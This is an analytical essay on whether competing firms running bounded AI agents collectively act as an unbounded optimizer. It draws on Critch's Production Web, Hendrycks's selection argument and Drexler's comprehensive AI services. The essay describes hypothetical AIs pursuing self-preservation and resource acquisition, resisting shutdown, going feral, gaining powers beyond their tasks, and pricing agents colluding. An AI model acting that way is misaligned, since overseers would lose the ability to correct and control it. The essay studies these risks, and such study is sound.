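# Whether bounded AI agents in competing firms add up to an unbounded optimizer

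## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Much of the theory of dangerous AI concerns a single system that pursues one goal without limit. Companies tend instead to use separate agents (programs that choose their own steps toward a task), each with a narrow job, a budget and a person who reads the result. Individually, these agents seem much safer. But the companies compete with one another, and competition can push a whole population of firms or organisms hard in one direction even if no member is aiming there. It is therefore an open question whether competing firms with limited agents would together amount to an optimizer without limits, and whether the result would be any safer than the single system.

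Take three courier companies in one city. People direct each company. A board sets the aims for the year, and managers decide what happens each week. Each company uses three AI agents. The routing agent receives the list of the next day's parcels at eight in the evening and has ten minutes of computing time to return a plan for the vans. The pricing agent draws up next week's price list. The advertising agent spends a fixed sum on one campaign and reports what it bought. Each agent shuts down when it finishes its task and cannot restart itself.

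The next morning, a manager issues another task. Yesterday's routes cost €4.10 a parcel and a rival has just cut its prices, so the manager now asks for €4.00. Each task ends, but nothing in it ends the series or sets a minimum for the target cost, so limits on each task do not limit the sequence. Inspecting the agents one by one, however thoroughly, will not reveal this, because it depends on the managers and the other two companies.

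### Bounded agents, satisficers and maximizers

A *bounded agent* is an agent with limits on its task, time, resources or permitted actions, so that it finishes and stops. A narrow goal alone does not make an agent bounded. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, yet turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery would serve it. "Find the cheapest routes there are" is open-ended in the same way. An agent told to "return the cheapest plan you can find in ten minutes on this machine" has little reason to acquire a second machine. Limits of this kind are ordinary engineering. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats resource budgets, decisions about when to terminate and escalation to a human supervisor as parts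 of one problem, which is how to allocate bounded resources to a goal.

A *maximizer* always prefers more of some quantity. A *satisficer* accepts the first option that reaches a set level. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), using the example of a person selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable. The seller assigns a value of 1 to any price of at least 15,000 dollars and 0 to any lower price, so dollars above that level add no value. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before the next one comes, so the seller takes the first offer that is at least 15,000 dollars.

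Holding out well for 25,000 dollars instead of taking 16,000 requires knowledge the seller does not have. This is part of Simon's reply to the objection that any sensible person would wait for the higher price. The lowest price the seller should accept on a given day equals the price they can expect by refusing that day and choosing well on every later day. To calculate it, the seller needs the probabilities of nearly all future offers. Real sellers start with a high minimum and adjust it as offers come in.

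A bounded agent may maximize or satisfice. The routing agent maximizes within its limits if it uses its ten minutes to search for the cheapest plan, and satisfices if it returns the first plan that gets every parcel delivered by six. Satisficing does not necessarily produce worse results than maximizing. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of research and found that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing where the odds are known, but can be highly effective where they are not. A courier that sets prices against two rivals rarely knows the odds, so satisficing may work well for it.

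The set level can move, though, and this is the part of Simon's account that matters most for the couriers. Over a run of choices, the level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) suggested that in the long run, choice with a moving level might even be equivalent to optimal choice, once the cost of searching is included. A company whose tasks all have fixed targets might then behave, over the years, much like a maximizer.

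This does not prove that competition raises targets. On Simon's account, aspirations rise in benign surroundings, and a price war among three couriers is not benign. The price war raises the performance a firm needs to survive. A firm can easily end up with modest aspirations and a survival threshold well above them.

### Limits on ability and limits on ambition

Much of the technical literature uses "bounded" in a different sense, to mean limited in ability. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) calls an agent bounded when a constraint on its information, architecture, resources or available actions keeps it from attaining its goals perfectly, or from doing so without cost. Its example is a calculator, which is effectively optimal at the arithmetic it supports but bounded at mathematics in general, since it cannot prove a theorem. *General agents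 contain world models* (2025) makes the idea exact with two numbers, a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n, where depth measures a goal's complexity. Neither number measures how much the agent would take if it could. With δ = 0.1 and n = 5, for example, the agent achieves any goal of depth up to five at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent would.

These are limits on ability. An agent has a limit on ambition if, past some level, getting more of what it seeks brings it nothing. An agent can have either limit without the other. Suppose one courier left its pricing agent running permanently with the instruction to raise revenue, and the agent was bad at it. The agent would be bounded by the definition of Hyland and colleagues, but no amount of revenue would be enough for it, and replacing it with a better model under the same instruction would remove its only limit. Drexler's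 example of the opposite case is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, at any level of intelligence.

Hyland and colleagues count fixed budgets, permission systems and incentives to accept good-enough solutions among their bounds, so their proposal covers limits on ambition as well as ability. But their definition measures how far an agent falls short of an ideal one. The distinction between ability and ambition matters because when a firm upgrades to a new model, limits that came from the old model's weakness disappear, but limits set by the task remain until a manager rewrites it.

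### Optimization without an optimizer

An *optimization process* is any process that reliably moves a system from many starting points toward a narrow set of outcomes, whether or not anything in it has a goal. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, acknowledges that no formal definition is generally accepted. The definition in Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) probably fits markets best, because it does not start by identifying an agent.

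Flint calls a whole physical system an optimizing system if it tends to move from a broad set of starting arrangements toward a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it still ends at the bottom after being pushed. Billiard balls in motion do not, since moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A tree also qualifies, because it keeps growing toward its full size after losing a branch, yet nobody can point to one part of it that does the optimizing and another that undergoes it.

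Such systems differ in how easily a small change gives them a new target, a property Flint calls retargetability. If a robot is moving a vase across a room, changing a few of the robot's memory registers will send the vase somewhere else. No comparably small change will make the ball roll to a different spot. Flint's closest example to the couriers is a person trying to make money. The person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and its target, a high bank balance, has "no upper bound". This makes it a case of *open-ended optimization*, an optimization process with no level at which it stops.

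The definition is broad enough to include trees and balls rolling into valleys. Dovetail notes that agents seem especially dangerous because, unlike such a ball, they are trying to bring about a change. Showing that a market is an optimization process therefore does little to settle whether anyone should worry.

### Three tests

It helps to ask three more specific questions. Does the system push in a consistent direction? Does the push lack a stopping point? Does the system resist correction, meaning that deliberate attempts to change its course tend to fail or not last?

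A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold house has a consistent direction, since it pushes the temperature toward 20 from any lower point. It also has a stopping point, because the boiler turns off at 20. If someone opens a window, the boiler burns more gas to make up for the lost heat. But anyone can easily correct the thermostat by turning the dial, and nothing in the system turns it back. A well-built machine can therefore have a lot of robustness against disturbances and no resistance to correction.

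*Selection* is the process by which some types grow in number and others shrink because of how they perform, as happens among bacteria in a patient who takes an antibiotic. Its direction depends on conditions and stays the same as long as they do. It has no stopping point. A variant that leaves one percent more descendants than its neighbours tends to spread, however many the neighbours already leave. Food and chemistry limit how fast a cell can divide, but selection still favours faster division at that limit.

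The antibiotic is an attempt at correction. It may kill nearly all the cells, but if a few resistant ones survive, their descendants fill the space, and the treatment has favoured the types it cannot kill. No bacterium is trying to resist the treatment, and each cell does only a small, finite thing before it divides or dies. A different drug may still clear the infection, so this resistance to correction is a matter of degree.

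The couriers are harder to place. Their market probably has a direction, even without maximizers. Simon's lecture quotes the economist Gary Becker's explanation that a rise in the price of something changes what people can afford, which tends to make them buy less of it under many decision rules, including quite irrational ones. A courier that charges more will therefore tend to lose parcels even if no customer maximizes anything. So the market pushes toward cheaper delivery, at least where customers can see the prices and switch.

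It is less clear whether that push has a stopping point. Simon observed that a firm can survive on a positive profit below the maximum, so it has some room to stop. How much room depends on its rivals. If one of them learns to deliver a parcel for €3.50 and cuts its price accordingly, a firm that was content with a cost of €4.00 may start losing money.

Whether correction works depends on who attempts it. If one courier keeps its vans off the streets at night, customers who want night delivery go to the other two, and the market carries on much as before. The first courier has met *competitive pressure*, the loss of customers, capital or survival that a firm suffers when it does worse than its rivals. If the city bans night deliveries for everyone, no courier loses that business to another, and the ban may well hold unless the firms find a way round it or persuade the council to drop it.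 Much of the dispute is about whether the market has a control like the thermostat's dial, which the bacteria lack, and who can use it.

### The single maximizer and the three views

People fear a single AI maximizer for two main reasons. The first is that its designers may specify the wrong goal, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that strong pressure to maximize one value also makes a system more likely to exploit loopholes that raise the measured output without satisfying its users. The second is that the AI may pursue *instrumental goals*, which are things an agent pursues because they help with another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list, as Drexler reports it, includes self-preservation and the acquisition of resources. These help with a wide range of goals, provided the goals are of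 indefinite scope and duration. An AI that maximized paperclips would have a use for every resource and a reason to stop people from switching it off, so it would do badly on all three tests. How likely such an AI is to succeed remains in dispute. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls it "astronomically unlikely" that the AI could achieve the instrumental goals needed to exterminate humanity, whereas *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists aggressive resource acquisition and self-preservation among the risks that researchers should analyze as more capable models appear.

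There are three main views on how the couriers relate to that AI. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, argues that competition can make the whole system dangerous through robust agent-agnostic processes, which continue no matter which agents carry out their steps. Drexler holds that many AI systems doing bounded tasks, which he calls comprehensive AI services, do not amount to a maximizing agent, even if the economy around them drifts toward more resources and better technology. The third view is that competition forces firms to produce efficiently but leaves their owners free to decide how to use the proceeds.

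## The case that competition turns the whole into an optimizer

Critch's argument begins with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front takes more responsibility for the route, and that person changes along the way, so you can predict where the group will end up without knowing who is leading it. Similarly, a *robust agent-agnostic process* continues when one participant drops out, and its steps get done no matter who does them. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explained in a comment that it covers cases where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain more than the particular agents who fill them. To understand such a market, Gilbert would look at monopolies, unions and industry's influence over its regulators before any single firm.

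When a group is walking to a restaurant, it can be easier to keep one person from eating there by persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere than by persuading that person to leave the group. Critch suspects that some dangerous processes involving AI are similar, in that fixing or shutting down one system or company would not stop the process and might be harder than changing the structure in which all the systems and companies operate.

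### The Production Web

Critch's main example is a story with several versions. In the first, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing software companies use it to build assistants for managers. The assistants read a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that are slow to automate fall behind, so others rush to adopt the software, and some even replace their chief executives with it.

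The most automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities then begin to trade mainly with one another. These firms and a new generation of robotic manufacturers form a group that Critch calls the Production Web, which can eventually operate with no input from any company outside it. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show the harm to consumers that an antitrust case would need. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until people die out.

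In the second version, coding assistants instead replace engineers first, and one of the automated firms later builds the software that replaces managers. In the third, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their own rules or become less important. In a fourth, automated organizations bargain in a new digital currency, and factories that build more factories appear early in the second year.

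The versions differ in who does what and when, but they all end the same way. Critch means this to show that competitive pressure to produce causes the outcome and that the particular firms and machines are interchangeable. The variants are weak evidence for this, because Critch wrote all the endings. He could as easily have written a version in which the strict countries agree on a common rule and keep to it. A reader who finds every version plausible has mostly learned that they already believed in strong market pressure, and Critch more or less concedes this. The variants are more useful for checking proposed remedies. A law that protected engineers' jobs, for example, would only turn the second story into the first.

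One of Critch's shorter stories is more relevant to firms that keep people in charge. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, each hoping to deter the other. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, officials read the output and decide, but they are under public orders to retaliate if they see an attack, so the same malfunction has the same result. A person who approves each step adds little safety if their instructions leave them only one acceptable answer. A courier manager who must match a rival's price or close the depot faces a milder form of the same constraint.

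### A control loop that is not an agent

Critch says a control loop, like the one in a thermostat, keeps a robust process on course. In a competitive market, customers and lenders compare producers, and the slow ones lose orders or credit. This loop favours faster production, and firms will replace managers or engineers first depending on which are cheaper to automate that year. Critch therefore thinks one can predict the general trend without predicting the individual events.

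He declines to call such a process an agent, although he sketches a definition that would allow it. Under that definition, a process is an agent if its boundary cuts across the boundaries of its members and it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them. He thinks using the definition here would confuse more than it helps, and this seems right. An agent can look for a way around an obstacle, but a market can do so only through the firms, customers and officials in it. If none of the couriers finds a loophole in a ban on night deliveries, the market has no separate planner that could find one.

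The choice of description also affects the choice of remedy. Someone who sees a crowd of agents will want each agent to have strong preferences against pushing people aside, while someone who sees a control loop will want to weaken the competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of dealing. Critch considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. He also thinks some robust processes would protect people, and he endorses a proposal for one, market-like competition among providers of regulation.

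### What has held competition back

The idea that competition can eliminate everything else people value is older than Critch's post. Its best-known statement in this literature is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander took the name Moloch, a god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for situations that everyone dislikes but nobody can escape by acting alone. He calls them multipolar traps. In such a trap, people competing for one thing get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest drop out. Once everyone left has done it, nobody has an advantage any longer, and the thing they gave up is gone.

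Alexander's clearest example is an island of rats. At first food is plentiful and the rats have time to make art. Their numbers grow until there is too little food, and a group that gives up art to spend more time foraging loses slightly fewer members in each generation. After enough generations no rat makes art, although no rat intended this.

Human societies are not like this island, and Alexander gives four reasons. Spare resources let people do things that do not help them compete. Physical limits restrict how far anyone can push workers. Firms have to please customers and attract staff. And people can coordinate through governments, guilds and social codes. He thinks technology weakens all of these, except perhaps coordination, which it can also help. For example, a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that is fighting for survival against other plantations still has to make coffee that Americans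 will buy and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the pressure to treat the pickers well disappears.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the argument seems to assume people are 100 percent selfish, and that assuming 95 percent instead would be enough for niceness to win. This reply has some force because a little goodwill can hold an agreement together, but goodwill helps less where the margin for survival is thin. The artistic rats lost for reasons other than selfishness, and a generous courier whose costs exceed the market price still runs out of money.

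Alexander took the idea further in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each change may be good for profits, but after the last one the company no longer serves any purpose outside the economy.

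It is much less clear that an economy could stop serving human demand in this way, and Alexander himself has doubts. He imagines a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other indefinitely without anyone else wanting either product. But the first companies must sell to people, the next ones to those companies, and so on, so every chain of demand should end with a human buyer. By the same reasoning, every chain of shareholders should end with human owners. Alexander suggests that this could fail if a closed loop formed by accident, or if small distortions accumulated over a hundred layers of companies, each serving a slightly wrong version of what the next one wants. He says he does not know enough economics to judge either possibility. He did not expect this future, since he thought a superintelligent AI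 would probably emerge from a laboratory first.

Critch's Production Web has the same gap. Its firms learn to operate without outside companies, but that does not explain why their owners would let them keep producing things no person wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has raised a version of this objection.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) offers a partial answer that generalizes the story of the coffee pickers. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well for two reasons: people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these institutions have needed people to function. Employers needed staff, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom could withdraw their cooperation. If AI does the work, people lose this second kind of influence even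 if they keep their rights.

The losses then spread from one institution to another. As wages make up less of the economy, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to cater to them. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated firms has more reason to listen to those firms, and the rules it writes may speed up automation. Voters would normally use the state to correct the economy, but by then economic pressures are shaping what the state does. In this account, all of this can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks and none seeks power or deceives anyone.

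Labour, votes and spending power have mostly risen together, so it is hard to tell how much of institutions' past good behaviour came from their need for labour. Pensioners supply little labour, yet many governments treat them generously, which suggests that votes alone can have considerable influence. But pensioners live among working relatives, in states that still depend on workers. No country has yet held elections while its economy needed almost no human labour. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines a related possibility, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but presents it as a severe but unlikely outcome.

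### Selection among the AI systems themselves

In all these accounts, competition acts on firms and institutions. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it will also act on the AI systems. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even reproduction. The couriers' pricing agents would meet them if the agents differed, if each new version built on an old one, and if managers renewed the versions that earned more and dropped the rest.

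These conditions do not determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks expects selfish traits to succeed, meaning traits that increase an AI's own spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends anything. This definition is very broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, which even a perfectly obedient research assistant could do.

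He gives several reasons for his prediction. One is that an agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will do better on the rare occasions when an illegal option is profitable. Another is that people are more likely to switch off an AI system that is easy to remove than one that daily operations depend on, so systems of the second kind accumulate over time. The first reason holds only if breaking the law is profitable after fines and lost customers, so it depends on how well the state enforces its laws. The second doesn't require lawbreaking, and it is plausible because firms already find it hard to replace old systems they depend on, such as accounting software.

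The most important part of Hendrycks's account for bounded agents is how they lose their bounds. In his example, a company's AI has spent a year producing successful advertisements from detailed descriptions. Checking its work now seems wasteful, so the company simply asks for a new campaign based on past successes. The AI can carry out such broad instructions more easily with a bank account, control over other AI systems and the power to hire people, so the company grants these too. The AI never has to ask for more freedom. Managers widen its task to save money, and companies that refuse to do so may lose ground to those that agree.

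Hendrycks cites game-playing programs as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, using a method that also worked for Go. It would have beaten Deep Blue easily but was much harder to understand. The comparison supports the claim that developers will give up transparency for performance. It does not show them removing limits on their systems' ambition, since AlphaZero's goal doesn't extend beyond the game it is playing.

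### Wild animals or domestic ones

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people stop aggressive dogs from breeding. Lewontin's conditions cover both blind selection and selection by a breeder with a goal, but only blind selection reliably produces selfishness. On this reading, Hendrycks proves that some kind of selection will occur, then draws conclusions that follow only if that selection is blind.

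According to Boudry and Friederich, the two cases differ in who controls reproduction. People decided which AI systems to build, release or withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. Engineers also make large planned changes and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas evolution in nature works mostly through small variations passed from parent to offspring. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that bred systems are safe, since an army could breed AI for lethality, as some people have bred dogs for fighting. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral" by copying themselves without supervision would be a grave danger.

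Their objection defeats the step from selection to selfishness. It weakens the argument about competition less, because the breeders compete too. Suppose a software vendor offers the couriers two pricing agents. One charges all customers the same, and the other charges more to those with no easy alternative. A manager may dislike the second agent and still buy it after both rivals have. The manager fully controls which agent the company uses but has little freedom in deciding what to select for. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that markets can produce results nobody intended, but argue that even ruthless competition need not favour selfish machines.

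In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. But they find the comparison with domestic animals too comforting. Farmers select for traits like the taste of milk, which don't narrow the gap in cognitive ability between people and animals, but developers select AI for cognitive ability itself, and people stay in control because theirs is superior. They add that selection continues after developers have made their choices. Platforms may favour systems that hold users' attention or evade filters, and adversaries favour those that are good at attacking.

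Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming any harder to control. This is much weaker evidence for agents whose tasks grow as they improve, because chess programs have kept the same bounded task. He also argues that having many breeders is normal. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the many kinds of dog, and similar variety should make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. That depends on the breeders wanting different things, whereas the three couriers all want cheaper deliveries because customers reward them for the same thing. When a platform or a criminal breeds harmful AI, Boudry says, the harm comes from human aims such as profit and not from blind evolution. Critch could accept this, since the process he describes is driven by such aims.

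They also disagree about how close current techniques are to open evolution. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests the result, so the system rewrites its own ability to write code. Boudry replies that people choose the coding tests, and success on those tests largely decides which agents produce successors. He seems to be right about who sets the criteria, and nothing in this system reproduces in the wild. If AI ever did, both sides expect it would be hard to eradicate, as resistant bacteria are. Boudry expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between antivirus companies and malware.

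### The couriers on this view

The couriers' market passes the test of direction fairly easily, if the direction is toward cheaper delivery with less human labour. It moves that way whichever company automates first, and whether that company starts with dispatchers or drivers. Critch's ending also requires the push toward production to continue when it no longer serves any customer. Here his argument has the same weakness as Alexander's example of steel and robots, because even a fully automated courier has no revenue without parcels to deliver.

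The view explains why a target of €4.00 a parcel is unlikely to be the last, but only while the rivalry continues. If one courier bought the other two, it could stop at €4.00 and keep the difference, at least until someone else entered the market. The view therefore shows that competition itself sets no lowest target, but not that the pressure to lower the target will never ease.

The argument that competition makes the whole resist correction is more persuasive about single firms than about governments. A courier that refuses to automate can lose its business to the other two, much as strict countries do in the third Production Web story. But a city's ban on night deliveries is hard to escape by moving abroad, because the deliveries have to happen in the city. A limit on the pricing software may fail if the company can run the software from another country. The stories assume an answer to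 whether governments would undercut one another or agree on a common rule. Critch believes the problems are tractable, so even on his account the process can be corrected, though probably not by companies acting individually.

Neither Critch nor Hendrycks shows such a process reaching catastrophe while every agent keeps to a small task. In the Production Web, software takes over management and engineering entirely, and in Hendrycks's scenario the narrow instructions are dropped before anything terrible happens. For the couriers, then, the view is mainly a prediction that their agents' limits will not last. The routing agent's ten minutes and the advertising agent's fixed sum would last only until one company found that it could earn more without these limits.

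## The case that a system of bounded services is not a maximizing agent

If companies keep widening their agents' tasks, as Hendrycks expects, limits on each agent will not last long. Drexler thinks they can last, even for systems far more capable than people. His model of comprehensive AI services rests on the premise that customers want work done, and that a system can do almost any piece of work without having goals beyond it.

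In this model, the pool of services is general, but no single service has to be. One service translates, another designs aircraft parts and another looks for faults in the designs. Some services develop new services when somebody needs one, so the pool can improve without any system rewriting itself. *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander's essay on Drexler's report, compares this with physical technology. Evolution produced a single human body that can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

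### Why rational parts need not make a rational whole

In the sixth section of his report, Drexler disputes an assumption he often met in discussions of AI safety, that a group of rational AI agents would in effect be one large agent. The assumption draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, it chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome. This can sound like a proof that any competent AI will try to get as much as it can.

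The theorem allows each service to be perfectly rational and still bounded. An agent that never acts meets the theorem's conditions, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. An agent that acts only once cannot make inconsistent choices. The couriers' routing agent could have a utility function that scores the plan it returns after ten minutes and gives no weight to anything that happens later.

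The services' utility functions also don't combine into one for the whole system because, as Drexler points out, there is no canonical way to add up utilities across agents. The theorem doesn't fix the unit of each agent's scale, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose the routing agent scores two plans for next week at 10 and 8, and the advertising agent scores them at 1 and 2. The first plan has the higher total, 11 to 10. Multiplying the advertising agent's scores by five changes none of its choices, but it gives the second plan the higher total, 18 to 15.

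A company doesn't need a canonical method, though. Its managers can pick a method, and they usually do, because their accounts convert both parcels and advertisements into euros. The argument shows that a common goal does not follow from the agents' separate goals, but it leaves open whether somebody supplies one.

Drexler adds that rational agents need not even reach a *Pareto optimal* outcome, one in which no party can be made better off without making another worse off. Suppose two of the couriers are each deciding whether to advertise. If neither does, each earns €50,000. If only one does, it earns €60,000 and the other earns €20,000. If both do, each earns €30,000. Each courier earns more by advertising, whatever its rival does, so both advertise and earn €30,000. An agent that owned both companies and wanted to maximize their combined profit would have advertised for neither.

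This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the two couriers form a single maximizer of profit. It is much less reassuring, because the example is one of Alexander's multipolar traps. The companies waste money because they fail to act as one agent. Critch, who also declines to call his processes agents, could accept the whole argument and remain just as worried.

Drexler considers it more fundamental that someone dealing with several agents can choose which of them to talk to. An engineer can ask one service to design a bridge and pay its competitor to find flaws in the design. Treating both services as a single entity assumes that the engineer cannot do this. Drexler also argues that the two services would not easily conspire if each is a fixed function, a program whose output depends only on its present input, because such a program cannot adapt its behaviour to another's purposes.

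The difference in structure is real, but it does not establish a difference in behaviour. The employees of a tobacco company can all hold different opinions, and the company may still sell as many cigarettes as it can. A second opinion changes what a system does only if the second adviser differs from the first and somebody with authority listens. If all three couriers rent the same routing model, a manager who consults all three versions will probably get much the same plan from each.

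Drexler's analysis of collusion suggests that the setting matters a great deal. He writes that collusion is easier when there are few participants, when they have similar histories and objectives, and when they make repeated decisions that everyone can observe. He had in mind a panel of AI advisers whose designers could avoid all of these conditions. The three couriers' pricing agents might meet most of them, because they publish new price lists every week and can read each other's. His sixth section shows that a system of agents *need* not behave like a maximizer, but it does not establish which systems will.

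### Optimization that narrows a system

Drexler argues in his eighth section that optimizing an AI system more strongly for a bounded task can make it less dangerous, contrary to the usual assumption. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers because its designers leave out whatever it doesn't need for racing. Abilities outside an AI system's task cost money and use computing time, so a developer who takes both into account will remove them. An economical translation system, for example, would not have the spare computation and knowledge that a plan to deceive users would require.

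He attaches conditions to this. The goal must be limited in space, time and scope, and the measure of success must penalize resource use and unwanted side effects. He calls these conditions natural for AI services. Penalizing resource use is natural enough, since companies pay for computing time, but they may have no similar incentive to penalize side effects. A courier company whose vans block a cycle lane pays nothing for it unless the city fines it, and optimizing the routes more strongly may put more vans there.

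The prediction about narrow abilities has not held up well. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Hyland and colleagues observe that by 2026 a single leading model may write code, plan over long periods, use tools and read private data. Developers have evidently found it worthwhile to train one general model and use it for many jobs, even though each job needs only a fraction of its abilities.

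This hurts his case less than one might expect, because he also held in 2019 that a system can know a great deal about the world and still have a narrow task. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he explicitly limits authority and resources rather than capability. Under his proposal, some models draw up alternative plans, people choose one, other systems carry it out within a set scope, and others report on the results. He thinks more intelligence is an advantage in each of these roles.

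The argument about race cars gave a reason to expect that economics would keep the systems narrow even if nobody required it. That reason no longer holds if the same model could do the pricing agent's job, the routing agent's job and the manager's. Only the company's permissions would then limit it to one job, and a company can change those in an afternoon.

### Drift without a will

Drexler argues in his nineteenth section that a bounded service has no use for instrumental goals, and that optimizing it for its task would discourage even planning to pursue them. But he thinks these goals reappear at the level of the whole system as *tropisms*, a word biologists use for growth in response to a stimulus, such as a plant bending toward light.

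A tropism in his sense comes from many local incentives and needs no overall plan. Programs that provide good service and don't disrupt their own operation tend to be kept in use, which looks like self-preservation. Competition drives hardware and software toward perfection, but this process consists of many loosely connected research tasks, each with an end. AI systems acquire resources by offering something valuable, or by theft and fraud. He says participants in today's global economy already pursue all these goals, and he calls the economy a "prototypical diffuse intelligent system".

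This concedes much of Critch's argument. Drexler accepts that the system as a whole drifts in a consistent direction, and he names no point at which the drift would stop. But he denies that the drift amounts to a will. He criticizes people who show that a system has a tropism, or a tendency to move in one direction, and then assume it can do everything a scheming agent could. He also argues that it is circular to claim that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to pursue these goals better, because only an existing agent could decide to do that.

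He seems right about this, and it affects whether people could correct such a system. If you turn a plant's pot, the plant will slowly bend back toward the window, but it will not stop you from closing the curtains. A market can likewise undo a small intervention without anticipating a large one, although the firms in it can foresee a costly regulation and hire lobbyists.

### What Drexler concedes

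In the title of his sixth section, Drexler says that a system of AI services "is not equivalent" to a utility-maximizing agent, but he qualifies this at the end of the section. He notes that people could combine services into the kind of agent he warns against, because services can be fully general. He also accepts that problematic agents might emerge without anyone intending it, because evolution produced powerful agents from lesser cognitive systems, including our own ancestors.

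His fourteenth section returns to the risk that services that interact closely might develop dangerous, agent-like behaviour. He sees no bright line between a rational maximizer and a system of simple reactions shaped by blind evolution, and he says that both designers of service systems and people who study agents need to look further into the conditions for avoiding such behaviour. One particularly difficult problem, he says, is that people may deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals such as making money. Elsewhere in the report he imagines a learning system with internet access and the goal of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts, which could bet on falling prices and then crash a power grid.

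Drexler expects bad interactions among services to be routine, and he takes some comfort in this because researchers will have plenty of experience with them before the stakes become extreme. That is plausible for failures that are easy to recognize. But if three pricing agents settle into a pattern that raises every courier's revenue, the managers may notice only the good quarterly results.

### Can the services compete?

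In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, written after several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo (2019) expects AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system exists. His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

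Ngo argues that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and it changed as he wrote. He could not see how to divide this work between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. A successful system might well have separate modules. But if people must understand what each module does and what passes between modules, he expects the system to lose to ones that learn their own internal organization. Without that requirement, "service" means very little, since one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

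In recent experiments that Hyland and colleagues review, groups of agents look more attractive for work that splits into parallel parts or distinct roles, but a single agent may do better when the work requires one continuous context or a long sequence of reasoning steps. A group would probably suit planning van routes in ten districts, and a single agent would suit deciding whether to leave the city.

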